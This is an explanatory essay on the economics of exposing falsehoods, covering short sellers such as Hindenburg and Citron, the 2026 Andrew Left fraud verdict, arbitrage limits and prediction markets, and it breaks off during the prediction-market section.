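# When Correcting a Falsehood Does Not Pay: Fraud, Fake Reviews, Fact-Checks and AI-Scaled Influence Operations

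## When correcting a falsehood pays

The economics of error correction deals with false information that people trust and who gains by exposing it. The standard example is financial markets, where a trader who concludes that a share price is too high can bet against it. The bet makes money if the price falls, and placing it helps push the price down. Most other sources of information lack this feature. Shoppers rely on star ratings and voters rely on news reports, but a person who discovers that a rating or report is false usually has nothing to bet on and no one to charge. Economists have studied this difference since the 1970s, mostly through work on share prices and public goods. Lawyers and philosophers have debated for much longer the related claim that truth tends to prevail wherever everyone may speak.

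### Trading against a wrong price

A deceptive signal is evidence people rely on, such as a price, a rating or a news report, that someone has deliberately made false. If a company invents revenue, its accounts are a deceptive signal. Investors who trust the accounts bid up the shares, and the share price then becomes false evidence of the company's worth too. Traders "fade" a signal when they bet against it because they think it is wrong. The word can also describe any action, in a market or outside one, that someone would gain from if a falsehood collapsed.

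The usual way to bet against a share price is a short sale. The trader borrows shares, sells them at today's price, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Someone who borrows 100,000 shares, sells them for $5 million at $50 each and buys them back for $2 million at $20 each makes $3 million before fees. The sale lowers the price a little by adding to the shares on offer, and if the trader publishes the evidence, shareholders sell too. The trader profits from the same fall that corrects the price, so traders have a reason to correct it even if they don't care about the truth.

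Short selling roughly resembles arbitrage, which means trading on a price gap until the gap closes. In the textbook version, a share costs $50 on one exchange and $51 on another, and a trader buys on the first and sells on the second at the same instant, with no capital and no risk. Betting against a fraud requires capital, because the lender of the shares wants collateral, and it carries risk, because the price may climb for a year before it drops. Economists use the term "limits of arbitrage" for such obstacles, which keep real traders from correcting wrong prices. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described them in a well-known model.

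### The profit test

A corrector is whoever bears the cost of finding, proving and publicising that a signal is false. Correction pays the corrector when

q × k × G − c − r > 0

where the letters stand for the following:

- **G** is the total gain, to everybody, when the falsehood collapses.
- **k** is the share of that gain the corrector keeps.
- **q** is the chance that the correction succeeds in time.
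- **c** is the cost of checking the signal and proving it false.
- **r** is the expected cost of waiting and of retaliation, such as fees on borrowed shares or a lawsuit from the people exposed.

The gain doesn't have to be money, as long as someone can roughly estimate its value. Many people correct falsehoods out of duty or irritation even when they lose more than they gain. The test shows where a system can no longer rely on self-interest and starts to depend on these people.

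Suppose the managers of a listed company have made up most of its sales, and a research firm suspects them. A short position like the one above would gain $3 million if the fraud came out, so k × G is $3 million. The firm puts q at 0.6, expects to spend $0.5 million on research, and sets its legal risk at $0.4 million. Its expected profit is 0.6 × $3 million − $0.5 million − $0.4 million, or $0.9 million, so it goes ahead. It would break even with q as low as 0.3. If the threat of a lawsuit from the managers raised the legal risk above $1.3 million, the firm would expect to lose money and would not pursue the fraud. The calculation overstates the expected profit because r should also include the firm's possible loss if the share price rose and forced it to buy back the shares at a higher price.

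Suppose a false rumour that the tap water is unsafe spreads through a town of 50,000 people, and each resident spends $100 on bottled water before the rumour dies out. Analysing the water and publicising the result well enough to settle the matter would cost $20,000. Here G is $5 million, which is larger than the short seller's whole stake in the fraud. The correction is nearly certain to work, so I take q as 1, and I take r as zero. A resident who paid for the analysis alone would save $100 and spend $20,000, losing $19,900, although the town would gain $5 million. Split evenly, the analysis would cost each resident 40 cents. But a resident who refuses to contribute still saves the $100 if the others pay, so each does best by waiting for someone else to pay.

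Economists call this free riding, because people benefit from a correction that someone else paid for. It follows from two properties of information described in *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation* (Stiglitz and Kosenko, 2024). Knowing a fact takes nothing away from others who know it, and it is hard to keep people from learning a fact once somebody acts on it. When investors who have researched a company buy its shares, the price goes up, and everyone watching the price learns for free that the company is probably sound. The investors therefore receive only part of the value their research has to the public, and they do too little of it. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) applies the same reasoning to corrections. It compares false content to pollution and fact-checking to the clean-up, and predicts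 that private actors will spend too little on fact-checking unless a government steps in. In the invented town, that would mean the council paying for the analysis out of taxes.

### Why some error has to remain

Even the market for shares, where k is far from negligible, cannot remove every error. Grossman and Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is pure chance, and traders can pay a cost c to learn the other part in advance. Those who pay buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad, which moves the price. The others try to infer the news from the price, but they can do so only imperfectly because the number of shares on offer also varies at random, which Grossman and Stiglitz call noise. A low price may mean bad news or merely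 a large supply. As more traders pay, the price conveys more of the news and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when those who pay do no better, after the cost, than those who do not.

Without noise, anyone can read the news from the price, so each trader who pays for it could stop paying and do just as well. Once they all stop, the price conveys no news and paying becomes worthwhile again, so no stable arrangement exists. A market in which research costs money therefore needs what the two economists call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", a lasting amount of error in prices that people can profit from finding.

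Their algebra puts a size on that error. The share of the variation in the purchasable news that the price fails to convey is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where e is the constant 2.718…, a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the news, and n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn divided by the variance of the part that nobody can. With n at 1 and a × c at 0.05, about 10.5 per cent of the variation stays hidden. Halving the cost brings it down to about 5 per cent, and the figure reaches zero only when research is free. The formula holds where some traders pay for the news and others do not. Grossman and Stiglitz proved their results for one family of preferences and for normally distributed returns, and offered the wider versions as conjectures.

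Noise does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More random trading makes the price harder to read, but it also makes private knowledge more profitable, so more traders pay for it. Where correctors can trade, more confusion therefore raises their profits and attracts more of them. In the invented town, by contrast, ten more rumours would leave the residents worse off without making it more profitable to test the water. The parallel is loose, since the model's noise comes from random supply and not from liars, but it suggests why a flood of falsehoods might work better against a public than against a liquid market.

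The profit test gives a cruder version of the limit. In the invented fraud, research and legal risk cost a total of $0.9 million and q is 0.6, so the firm needs a short position that would gain more than $1.5 million. It will not pursue frauds that offer a smaller gain, no matter how sure it is that they exist.

### Wrong prices that nobody can exploit

Economists call a price efficient relative to a person's knowledge if that person cannot predict which way it will move on average. An efficient price may still jump tomorrow.

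A predictable error in house prices is hard to profit from. Suppose a house sells for $500,000 in an overheated town, where anyone who studies the local economy can see that it will fetch about $400,000 in two years. The price is inefficient, but nobody can borrow the house, sell it, and return an identical one later, so sceptics can't bet against it. They can decline to buy, which protects their own savings and removes a few bids. The remaining bidders are optimists, and as long as there are enough of them to buy every house on the street, they set the price. The market is then inexploitable, meaning that prices are predictably wrong but nobody can profit from knowing it, except owners who sell.

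Only overpricing persists in this way. If the same house were listed at $300,000, any investor could buy it and wait, and competing bids would soon raise the price to what the house is worth. A buyer in such a market should therefore expect to find many overpriced houses and few bargains.

Refusing to believe a rumour is like refusing to buy the house. A resident who works out that the tap water is fine drinks it and saves $100, but the neighbours believe the rumour as much as before. In the profit test, inexploitable signals are those with k close to zero, however large G is. A false signal can persist even when many people know it is false, and the number who know doesn't indicate how soon it will be corrected.

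### The marketplace of ideas

A long tradition holds that public debate corrects itself without any such payment. Truth on the Market's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023) traces it from John Milton's *Areopagitica* through John Stuart Mill to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Some writers still put the conclusion without hedging. According to The Daily Economy's *John Milton, Eric Weinstein, and the Battle for the Marketplace of Ideas*, truth ultimately wins when it can fight falsehood in the open. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

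1. Nobody stops people from stating either the falsehood or the correction.
2. Somebody who can show that the claim is false takes the trouble to do so in public.
3. The correction reaches the people who heard the falsehood.
4. Those people can tell the better-supported claim from the worse one.
5. Once they accept the correction, the falsehood stops influencing them.

Therefore, over time, true beliefs displace false ones.

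Critics have focused mostly on the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* cites behavioural economics and social psychology as evidence that human reasoning is seriously limited, and reports that few scholars now believe open debate inevitably yields truth. Thorson and Stohler, in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, challenge the assumption that a corrected falsehood loses its influence. They describe an experiment in which one group read a news article containing a false claim about a political candidate, followed by a correction. A second group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither. People who read the correction stopped believing the claim but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen it. Thorson calls these lingering effects "belief echoes".

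In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, competition keeps publishers truthful only if enough readers can spot lies. Publishers earn money from visits. Discerning readers visit only for true reports, while the rest cannot tell the difference. A lie costs some fraction of what a true report costs to produce. If both kinds of reader value news equally, publishers print only the truth when the share of discerning readers exceeds one minus that fraction. When lies cost half as much as true reports, more than half the readers must be discerning. When they cost a tenth as much, more than 90 per cent must be, so any technology that makes lies cheaper, including AI, raises the required share. The model understates the incentive to be honest because its publishers have no reputation to lose. But it also assumes that discerning readers check everything at no cost, which leaves out an expense that the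 profit test counts.

The profit test bears on the second premise in the list, that somebody will take the trouble. Holmes's comparison with a market misses a difference. A baker who sells better bread than the shop next door gets the customers' money, but a person who circulates a better-supported claim gets nothing from most of those who come to believe it. *Why it's so hard to fix the information ecosystem*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, is subtitled "Misinformation is a job; correcting misinformation is a hobby". Smith points out that somebody who persuades a thousand people on social media that vaccines are safe may save a life but will not get paid for it, whereas people who spread the opposite message often have podcasts to promote or a salary to earn. He doubts the popular belief that refuting nonsense always takes far more effort than producing it,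 since others can link to one good refutation for years. That is a fair point about c, but it does little for k, because each new reader of the refutation is another free rider.

Defenders of the marketplace of ideas can reasonably reply that they never claimed truth always wins. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, calls the claim that free speech inevitably leads to truth a straw man that no serious advocate holds, though The Daily Economy comes close to holding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Mill as claiming that open discussion finds truth better than an arbiter who declares what is true and suppresses the rest. Rice (2026) argues similarly in *The Misinformation Challenge* that giving governments or concentrated private powers the right to dictate truth endangers democracy more than misinformation does. The profit test does not refute that comparison. Free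 riding explains why a society gets too few corrections, but it gives no reason to trust a censor, who may lose nothing by suppressing a true statement. At most, it supports paying for more corrections, and only if there is an audience that wants them.

Rice also responds to the profit test itself, arguing that candidates for office have strong incentives to find and publicise their opponents' false claims, and that professional standards push news organisations to sort truth from falsehood. So k is sometimes large outside finance, because a rival badly hurt by a falsehood has a reason to pay for correcting it. Suppose the rumour in the invented town also costs the water company $300,000 in lost sales. The company would then pay for the $20,000 analysis even if it thought the chance of convincing anyone was only one in ten. The claim that nobody earns anything by exposing lies outside financial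 markets is therefore too strong, and each case depends on whether the harm falls heavily on someone able to respond.

Rivals can't be relied on to correct only falsehoods, because they profit from damaging an opponent's true claims as well as false ones. A short seller who attacks an honest company will usually lose money when the accounts hold up. But a candidate who attacks an honest opponent may win the election before anybody checks, and the water company would call its water safe whether it was or not. Listeners know this and discount what interested parties tell them, which lowers q for the honest ones too. Many falsehoods also have no injured rival. In a town whose water company bills a flat fee, the rumour that costs 50,000 people $100 each hurts nobody enough to make them answer it.

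## Short sellers who expose corporate fraud

A short seller deliberately creates a financial reason to expose a lie, whereas the water company in the invented town had one only because the rumour happened to hurt its sales. An outsider with no prior connection to a company that fabricates its revenue can sell its shares short and then stand to gain by exposing the fraud. Some investors have built firms around this trade, and few other ways of exposing a lie have paid as well. Many of those firms have since closed, and in June 2026 a Los Angeles jury found one of the best-known people in the business guilty of securities fraud.

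### How an activist campaign works

Unlike most short sellers, activist short sellers publish their positions and their reasons, hoping other investors will sell too. A campaign usually has four steps.

1. **Research.** The firm looks for a company whose accounts or claims do not add up. It reads regulatory filings, talks to former employees, and sometimes sends someone to look at a factory.
2. **Position.** The firm sells the shares short, or buys put options, which are contracts that gain value when a share price falls. It has to do this before it publishes, because afterwards the price will already have dropped.
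3. **Publication.** The firm posts its evidence online, discloses that it is short, and argues with the company's rebuttal.
4. **Closing.** The firm buys the shares back, which traders call covering. Many activists start covering within hours of publishing.

A small short seller can correct a large company's share price by publishing its research. A fund with $5 million cannot move the share price of a $5 billion company by short selling, but it can persuade some shareholders to sell. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016), Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian found that arbitrageurs with little money could profitably correct overpricing this way, even when the shares were hard to borrow.

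In the profit test, the size of the position determines how much of the gain the firm keeps, and publication raises the chance of success and shortens the wait. Publication also invites lawsuits and threats, which raise r. An activist who closes the position on the first day profits from the market's reaction to the report, whether or not anyone proves the fraud.

### Hindenburg Research and the charges that followed its reports

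Nathan Anderson founded Hindenburg Research in 2017. Its best-known early target was Nikola, an American company that planned to build electric and hydrogen lorries. Nikola had released a video of one of its lorries moving along a road. In September 2020 Hindenburg reported that the company had towed the lorry to the top of a hill and let it roll down. Nikola replied that it had never claimed the lorry was driving under its own power. Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, resigned as chairman within two weeks. Prosecutors charged him in 2021 with lying to investors, and a jury convicted him in October 2022. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

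Nikola's video had been public since early 2018. The company's shares started trading on a stock exchange in June 2020, and Hindenburg's report came three months later. Before the listing, anyone who had worked out the truth had no shares to sell short. One case can't establish that the listing led to the report, but the timing matches what the profit test would predict.

Hindenburg's later report attacking Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, had slower consequences. It came out in August 2024. Jenkins, in *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects*, reports that in November 2026 the company acknowledged a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, about matters Hindenburg had raised first. Super Micro also acknowledged that federal prosecutors had charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, over an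 alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors did not charge the company.

Charges like these are weaker evidence of Hindenburg's accuracy than they appear. A subpoena is only a demand for documents, and the prosecutors may have had their own sources. Hindenburg also chose companies that looked suspicious, so some of them might have ended up in court without its help. A fair measure of its accuracy would also have to count the reports that led to nothing. Nikola is stronger evidence because Hindenburg's central claim was specific, the company's answer did not deny it, and a jury later heard the evidence.

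### Why a correct bet can lose money

A trader can be right about a price and still run out of money before it corrects. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with a trade that looks almost free of risk. Two nearly identical contracts on German government bonds sell for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second will make DM5,000 when the prices meet, but must first deposit DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another DM5,000. The trade will still make money when the prices meet, but only if the trader can come up with the extra deposit.

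Most professionals who trade against wrong prices use other people's money. Their clients usually can't judge the trades, so they judge the trader by recent results. When a wrong price moves even further from the correct one, the trade becomes more attractive, but the trader's results get worse. Clients therefore tend to withdraw their money when it would do the most good. Shleifer and Vishny treat this as reasonable behavior, because a client who sees a loss can't tell bad luck from incompetence and has reason to suspect some of each.

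Their model has three periods and one asset, whose true value is 1. Arbitrageurs know the value, but their clients and the "noise traders", who buy and sell on mistaken beliefs, do not. (In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, noise came from a random supply of shares instead.) In the third period the noise traders learn the value too, and the price goes to 1. Until then they are too pessimistic, and the "shock" is the amount by which their spending on the asset falls short of its value. There is one unit for sale, so the price equals the total that traders spend on it.

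In the first period the shock is 0.3, so noise traders spend 0.7. Arbitrageurs have 0.2 and invest all of it, which makes the price 0.90. In the second period the shock grows to 0.4, and noise traders spend only 0.6. The price then depends on how much money the arbitrageurs have left, which depends on their clients.

| What clients do after the loss | Arbitrageurs' funds | Second-period price |
|---|---|---|
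| Top the funds back up to 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Add nothing and withdraw nothing | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Withdraw money, with a sensitivity of 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 |
| Withdraw money, with a sensitivity of 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 |

With a sensitivity of 1.2, a loss of 10 per cent shrinks the funds by 12 per cent, because clients withdraw another 2 per cent. The withdrawals force arbitrageurs to sell some of the asset, which lowers the price and deepens the loss. The figures in the table already include this feedback. Anyone who buys at 0.764 is certain to gain 31 per cent by the third period, compared with 11 per cent at the first-period price. Yet the arbitrageurs cut their holding from 0.222 of a unit to 0.214, bailing out, as Shleifer and Vishny put it, "when opportunities are the best".

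With a sensitivity of 1.2, withdrawals account for less than a quarter of the gap between 0.80 and 0.764. The rest comes from arbitrageurs losing money that nobody replaces. Withdrawals dominate only when clients are much more nervous, as in the last row of the table.

Noise-trader risk is the danger that mistaken traders will become even more mistaken before they correct their views. It weakens price correction even before any loss occurs. In the example, arbitrageurs invest everything in the first period only if the chance of a deeper shock is below about 0.35. If that chance is 0.5, they invest 0.174 and keep the rest in reserve, so the price starts at 0.874 instead of 0.90.

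Shleifer and Vishny consider several reasons why the problem might be milder in practice. Clients may be slow to leave, a fund with many different positions will not lose on all of them at once, and some hedge funds lock money in for one to three years. They answer that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral loses value, often before clients can get out, and that long lock-ups are rare because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. Fresh money could also come from outside, but traders who specialise in other markets lack the knowledge and reputation to step in with other people's money, especially after a large shock, when most of the specialists have already committed their funds. The model covers a special case, because its arbitrageurs know that the price will be right in the third period, whereas a short seller doesn't know when, or whether, a fraud will collapse.

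Shorting an overpriced stock carries similar risks to buying an underpriced one. Overly optimistic noise traders can push the price further above the true value, so the short seller loses money even as the potential profit from the bet grows. Clients withdraw, the lender of the shares demands more collateral, and the short seller has to buy shares back, which pushes the price up again. Shorting is more dangerous than buying, however. A person who buys $5 million of shares can lose at most $5 million, but someone who shorts 100,000 shares at $50 must return them whatever they cost, and loses $7 million if the price reaches $120. The short position also grows as it loses money, from $5 million to $12 million in this case, while a buyer's position shrinks.

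### The decline of short selling

Early in 2021, small investors coordinating on Reddit, an online discussion site, bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop, which several hedge funds had shorted. The rising price forced short sellers to buy shares back, which raised the price further, a process traders call a short squeeze. According to Accounting Today's *Fraud verdict deals blow to short sellers' dwindling ranks*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, the losers included the hedge fund Melvin Capital and a firm run by Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research. The same small investors' enthusiasm for AMC Entertainment and BlackBerry surprised other short sellers. Daniel (2024), in *Short-seller Andrew Left is betting against GameStop again*, reported that Left lost 100 per cent on the GameStop bet but shorted the stock again three years later, still calling it extremely overvalued.

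Mehrdad Samadi, a finance professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg that commission-free trading and the growing number of small investors had made shorting riskier since the pandemic. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, small investors can now produce a larger second shock with little warning. A short seller can no longer judge the risk from the company's accounts alone, because a stock with many short sellers is a target for a squeeze.

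The decline began well before 2021. The number of hedge funds that mainly bet on falling prices dropped by more than 70 per cent between 2008 and 2024, according to Hedge Fund Research figures cited by Accounting Today. New activist campaigns peaked in 2015 and have fallen sharply since. Jim Chanos, famous for betting against the energy company Enron before its accounting fraud came out, decided in 2023 to close his funds. Anderson told investors in early 2025 that he would disband Hindenburg, writing that the work had meant "missing a lot of the rest of the world". Carson Block, who founded the activist firm Muddy Waters, has said that he has received death threats.

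Those figures count funds and campaigns, so they don't show how many frauds now go unexposed. Funds with other strategies also sell short. Some of the closures happened because a long rise in share prices, driven by a few large technology companies, hurts anyone who mainly bets on falls, however good they are at spotting fraud. But these closures have a similar effect on the correction of falsehoods, because the funds used their trading profits to pay the forensic accountants and lawyers that an exposure requires.

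### United States v. Left

Left had published research as Citron for years and was a regular guest on business television. In July 2024 the Justice Department charged him with fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. The SEC's *Andrew Left, and Citron Capital, LLC* (2024) alleged a $20 million scheme in which he used Citron's website and social media on at least 26 occasions. After a 15-day criminal trial, the jury convicted him on 1 June 2026 on 13 of 17 counts, one for running a securities fraud scheme and 12 tied to particular trades. It acquitted him on the other four.

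Prosecutors argued that Left had misled readers about his own trading, and did not try to prove that his research was wrong. According to Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, Left allegedly took a position, often through options that were about to expire, published commentary that moved the price, and closed the position while the price was still well short of the target he had announced. He allegedly made more than $21 million this way. Levine (2026), in *Sometimes Andrew Left Was Right*, compared the government's theory to a pump-and-dump in reverse. In an ordinary one, someone buys a stock, talks it up and sells it to the people who listened.

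One of the clearest examples was Left's bet that shares in Nvidia, the chip company, would rise. According to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Left wrote to a portfolio manager about Nvidia in November 2018, asking whether the manager wanted to "make some fast money" and suggesting that the thesis could come from the best ideas in other analysts' notes. Later that morning he bought options that would gain if Nvidia's shares rose in the next three days. With the shares at about $143.64, Citron announced on Twitter that it was buying, and added "We see $165 before we see $120". Less than two hours later Left had sold every position he held before the tweet, at a profit of at least $960,000. The shares were then at $150 to $151, up about 5 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent rise he had publicly predicted.

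The defence replied that Left had said nothing false. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to companies that short sellers might target, sets out the legal arguments. The defence argued that requiring a commentator to reveal trading plans would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. It also argued that readers had lost only information about Left's intentions, and had received the shares or the money they traded for. The government answered that someone who volunteers a position must tell the whole truth about it, so announcing a purchase while planning to sell within hours is a half-truth. Left's lawyers lost this argument before the trial. He repeated the defence afterwards, writing "Not once did anyone say I lied" in a post on Citron's X account that the Reuters reporter Michelle Price quoted.

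Much of the dispute was over the word "may" in Citron's disclaimer, which said it may trade at any time. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who watched most of the trial, says that prosecutors objected to "may" because Left knew that he would trade. The judge, Virginia Phillips, also referred to half-truths in her jury instructions. Block argues that she borrowed the idea from a Supreme Court case about what companies must disclose when they register shares, and that Citron was not such a company.

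But prosecutors relied on more than omissions. The Justice Department describes a CNBC appearance in which Left called a company a fraud and claimed to have covered only a "small size" of his position, when he had closed most of it earlier that day. If that account is right, the statement was false. The original indictment, which the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left* summarises, also alleged that Left had used invented invoices to hide payments from a hedge fund while presenting himself as independent.

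Left has since challenged the verdict in two motions. In June, his lawyers sought a mistrial because the jury had used an outdated form and found him guilty on an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, that was never part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). A later motion for a new trial concerns Daniel Bachus, a prosecution witness and the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, a company Citron had written about. In August the company disclosed an investigation into suspicious trades in its shares and put Bachus on leave, although nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say Bachus was the only prosecution witness who tied Left to outright misstatements, and that the jury should have known about the investigation. Jenkins reported in November that the court had scheduled argument on the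 motion for 1 December 2026 and sentencing for 8 December. Left faces up to 25 years in prison on the scheme count, though judges often give white-collar defendants less than the maximum.

### Punishing manipulation without silencing honest critics

In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, a Yale accounting professor who has used some of Left's research in his teaching, said the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". He argued that they now fear federal audits and market manipulation charges if they publish criticism and then quickly close their positions. Some investors in such funds told Institutional Investor that they would wait for the appeal before deciding whether to continue. Anders and colleagues, however, say that short sellers' reports can badly hurt a company even when the claims have no merit, and that it is an open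 question whether the verdict will discourage publication. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Anders and colleagues' firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, advises companies that short sellers attack, and the verdict threatens Block's business.

The quick exit protects an honest activist from noise-trader risk, but it also makes dishonesty profitable. The hypothetical fraud from the previous section shows both effects. The activist firm shorts 100,000 shares at $50, spends $0.5 million on research and estimates its legal risk at $0.4 million. If it waits for the fraud to collapse, there is a 0.6 probability that the price falls to $20 and the firm gains $3 million. Otherwise small investors drive the price to $80, and the firm has to buy back at a loss of $3 million. On average it gains $0.6 million from trading, less than its $0.9 million in costs, so it would leave the fraud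 alone.

Now suppose the firm covers its short position on the day it publishes. There is a 0.9 probability that the report lowers the price to $38, which gains the firm $1.2 million. Otherwise the price does not move. The average gain is $1.08 million, or $0.18 million after costs. If a rule forced the firm to hold the position until the fraud collapsed, the fraud would go unexposed.

But a liar could make the same trade without doing any research. If readers were as likely to believe the report and the legal risk were the same, the liar would make $0.68 million, almost four times the honest firm's profit. The short position no longer rewards accuracy, because the trader closes it before anyone finds out who was right. Lying is less profitable than research only if the liar's expected legal and reputational cost is more than $0.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the honest firm. So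 honest activism depends on courts and readers being able to tell honest reports from false ones.

Concern for reputation discourages some false reports. Hindenburg and Muddy Waters published under their own names, and readers would have learned to ignore them after a few baseless reports. *Short and Distort* (2020), by the legal scholar Joshua Mitts, examines 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017 by pseudonymous writers, who lacked that constraint. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply, which Mitts attributes to manipulation. He estimates the resulting mispricing at more than $20 billion. He also found that some writers changed pseudonyms after losing credibility. The study measures price changes and doesn't check each allegation, so it can't show how many of the reports were false. It also covers the kind of author most likely to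 lie.

It can be hard to tell whether a short seller was right, even years later. In 2012 Left published a report claiming that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent and had misstated its accounts. A Hong Kong tribunal found in 2016 that he had spread false or misleading information, and it banned him from trading there for five years. Evergrande defaulted in 2021, a court ordered its liquidation in January 2024, and Chinese regulators found that it had greatly inflated its revenue in 2019 and 2020. These later events don't prove that its 2012 accounts were false, but they make the accusation for which Left was punished much more plausible.

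The Left verdict instead distinguishes people who disclose their trading plans from people who conceal them. Fenwick notes that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue, and that regulators pursued some of his targets for fraud. So the law he broke does not directly separate true reports from false ones. Fenwick presents this as useful to its readers, because a company can now threaten a short seller whose research it can't refute. That could raise the legal risk for accurate critics as well as for liars, and companies with something to hide would have the most reason to make such threats.

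If a plain disclosure is enough, though, activist short sellers can easily avoid much of the legal danger. Muddy Waters used to warn that it intended to cover a substantial majority of a short position after publishing, and has since added the words "possibly all". Block calls this the Left Disclosure. After Left's indictment, Kerrisdale Capital, another activist firm, told readers to assume that it had shorted a great deal of the stock just before publishing and would buy it back immediately afterwards. Investors who know this may sell less eagerly, which would cut into the activists' profits. But the evidence in a good report doesn't depend on how long its publisher stays short. Shareholders who learned that Nikola's lorry had rolled down a hill had a reason to sell, regardless of what Hindenburg did next. A report that relied on Citron's name and a dramatic price target would lose much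 of its force.

The risk to honest firms is greater if prosecutors treat the quick exit itself as the offence. Dorsey left the trial believing that the government dislikes activists taking a large position, publishing and leaving quickly, whatever their disclaimer says. A prosecutor with that view would be asking activists to carry the noise-trader risk that a quick exit lets them avoid, and few could raise the money to do so. The federal government also pays some short sellers as whistleblowers, but only after an investigation succeeds.

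## Prediction markets and bets against false claims

Short sellers can attack a false claim only if it props up the price of something they can borrow and sell, usually a company's shares. A prediction market gets round this limit by selling contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people can bet on events such as elections, court rulings and football matches. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) cites an estimate by an analyst at the bank Macquarie that consumer volume on these markets reached a record $30.8 billion in November 2026, almost six times the figure a year earlier. Kalshi, an American exchange, handled $20.1 billion of it.

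Suppose a false rumour spreads that the government will cancel November's election, and believers bid the price of a "yes" contract up to 30 cents. Someone who knows the rumour is false can buy a "no" contract for 70 cents and collect $1 in November, a profit of 30 cents and a return of 43 per cent. If "yes" costs p and the true chance is t, each "no" contract earns p − t on average. Buying "no" also lowers the "yes" price, because every new contract needs a buyer on each side and the people willing to pay 30 cents for "yes" run out. The believers pay the doubter's profit, whereas in the town with the water rumour, believers owed nothing to the person who disproved it.

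### How a wrong price survives

At one point in the 2016 American presidential campaign, prices on the prediction market PredictIt implied a 60 per cent chance that Hillary Clinton would win, while those on Betfair, a bigger international exchange, implied 80 per cent. A trader who bought Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would have spent 80 cents and received a dollar if either candidate won. But PredictIt accepted only Americans, and Americans could not legally bet on Betfair.

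An American who trusted Betfair's figure could still buy Clinton contracts on PredictIt and hope. PredictIt allowed a stake of $850 per contract, took 10 per cent of profits, and charged 5 per cent on withdrawals. Federal and state income tax could take another 37.3 per cent of the winnings. If a losing bet brought no tax relief, the sums looked like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stake, buying about 1,417 contracts at 60 cents | $850 |
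| Profit if Clinton wins | $567 |
| Profit after the 10 per cent fee | $510 |
| Withdrawal fee on $1,360 | −$68 |
| Tax on $510 | −$190 |
| Left over if Clinton wins | $252 |
| Average gain: 0.8 × $252 − 0.2 × $850 | about $31 |

Without the fees and taxes, the average gain would have been $283. Few people would open an account, move money and risk $850 for $31.

Even without the $850 limit, traders with unlimited money would have left most of the gap open, because with the same fees and taxes, buying stops being profitable once the price reaches about 63 cents. For someone who owed no tax, that price is about 74 cents. Traders therefore could not profit from correcting PredictIt's price over a wide range, and someone who read it as the best available estimate had no way of knowing that.

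Kedrosky, in *Kamala Harris, Prediction Markets, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, describes a similar gap in 2024, when PredictIt and Polymarket, a newer market, differed by 9 points on Kamala Harris's chances and stayed apart. Users commented on Polymarket that its price looked too low, and complained that anyone buying Michelle Obama contracts was giving money away. Overpricing of hopeless candidates is hard to remove even without fees. If such a candidate trades at 2 cents, a doubter has to tie up 98 cents until election day to earn 2, and a savings account may pay more. Claims that take years to settle have the same problem. The 43 per cent return on the election rumour is only about 13 per cent a year if the money is locked up for three years.

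Traders are better at removing contradictions within a single market. If a set of contracts covers every possible winner of an election, exactly one will pay $1, so the prices should add up to $1. Someone who buys the whole set for 97 cents earns 3 cents without knowing anything about politics. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched Polymarket for prices that did not add up and for the traders who exploited them. But such trades only make the prices consistent. If the market prices a race at 70–30 and the true odds are 30–70, the prices still add up to $1, and only someone who knows about the race can profit.

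### Paying to move the price

Once journalists and officials start quoting market prices, those prices can become a deceptive signal. A campaign might buy its own candidate's contracts to make the candidate look like the favourite. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who may not be the best informed. They also see a paradox, since the more people trust market forecasts, the more there is to gain by distorting them.

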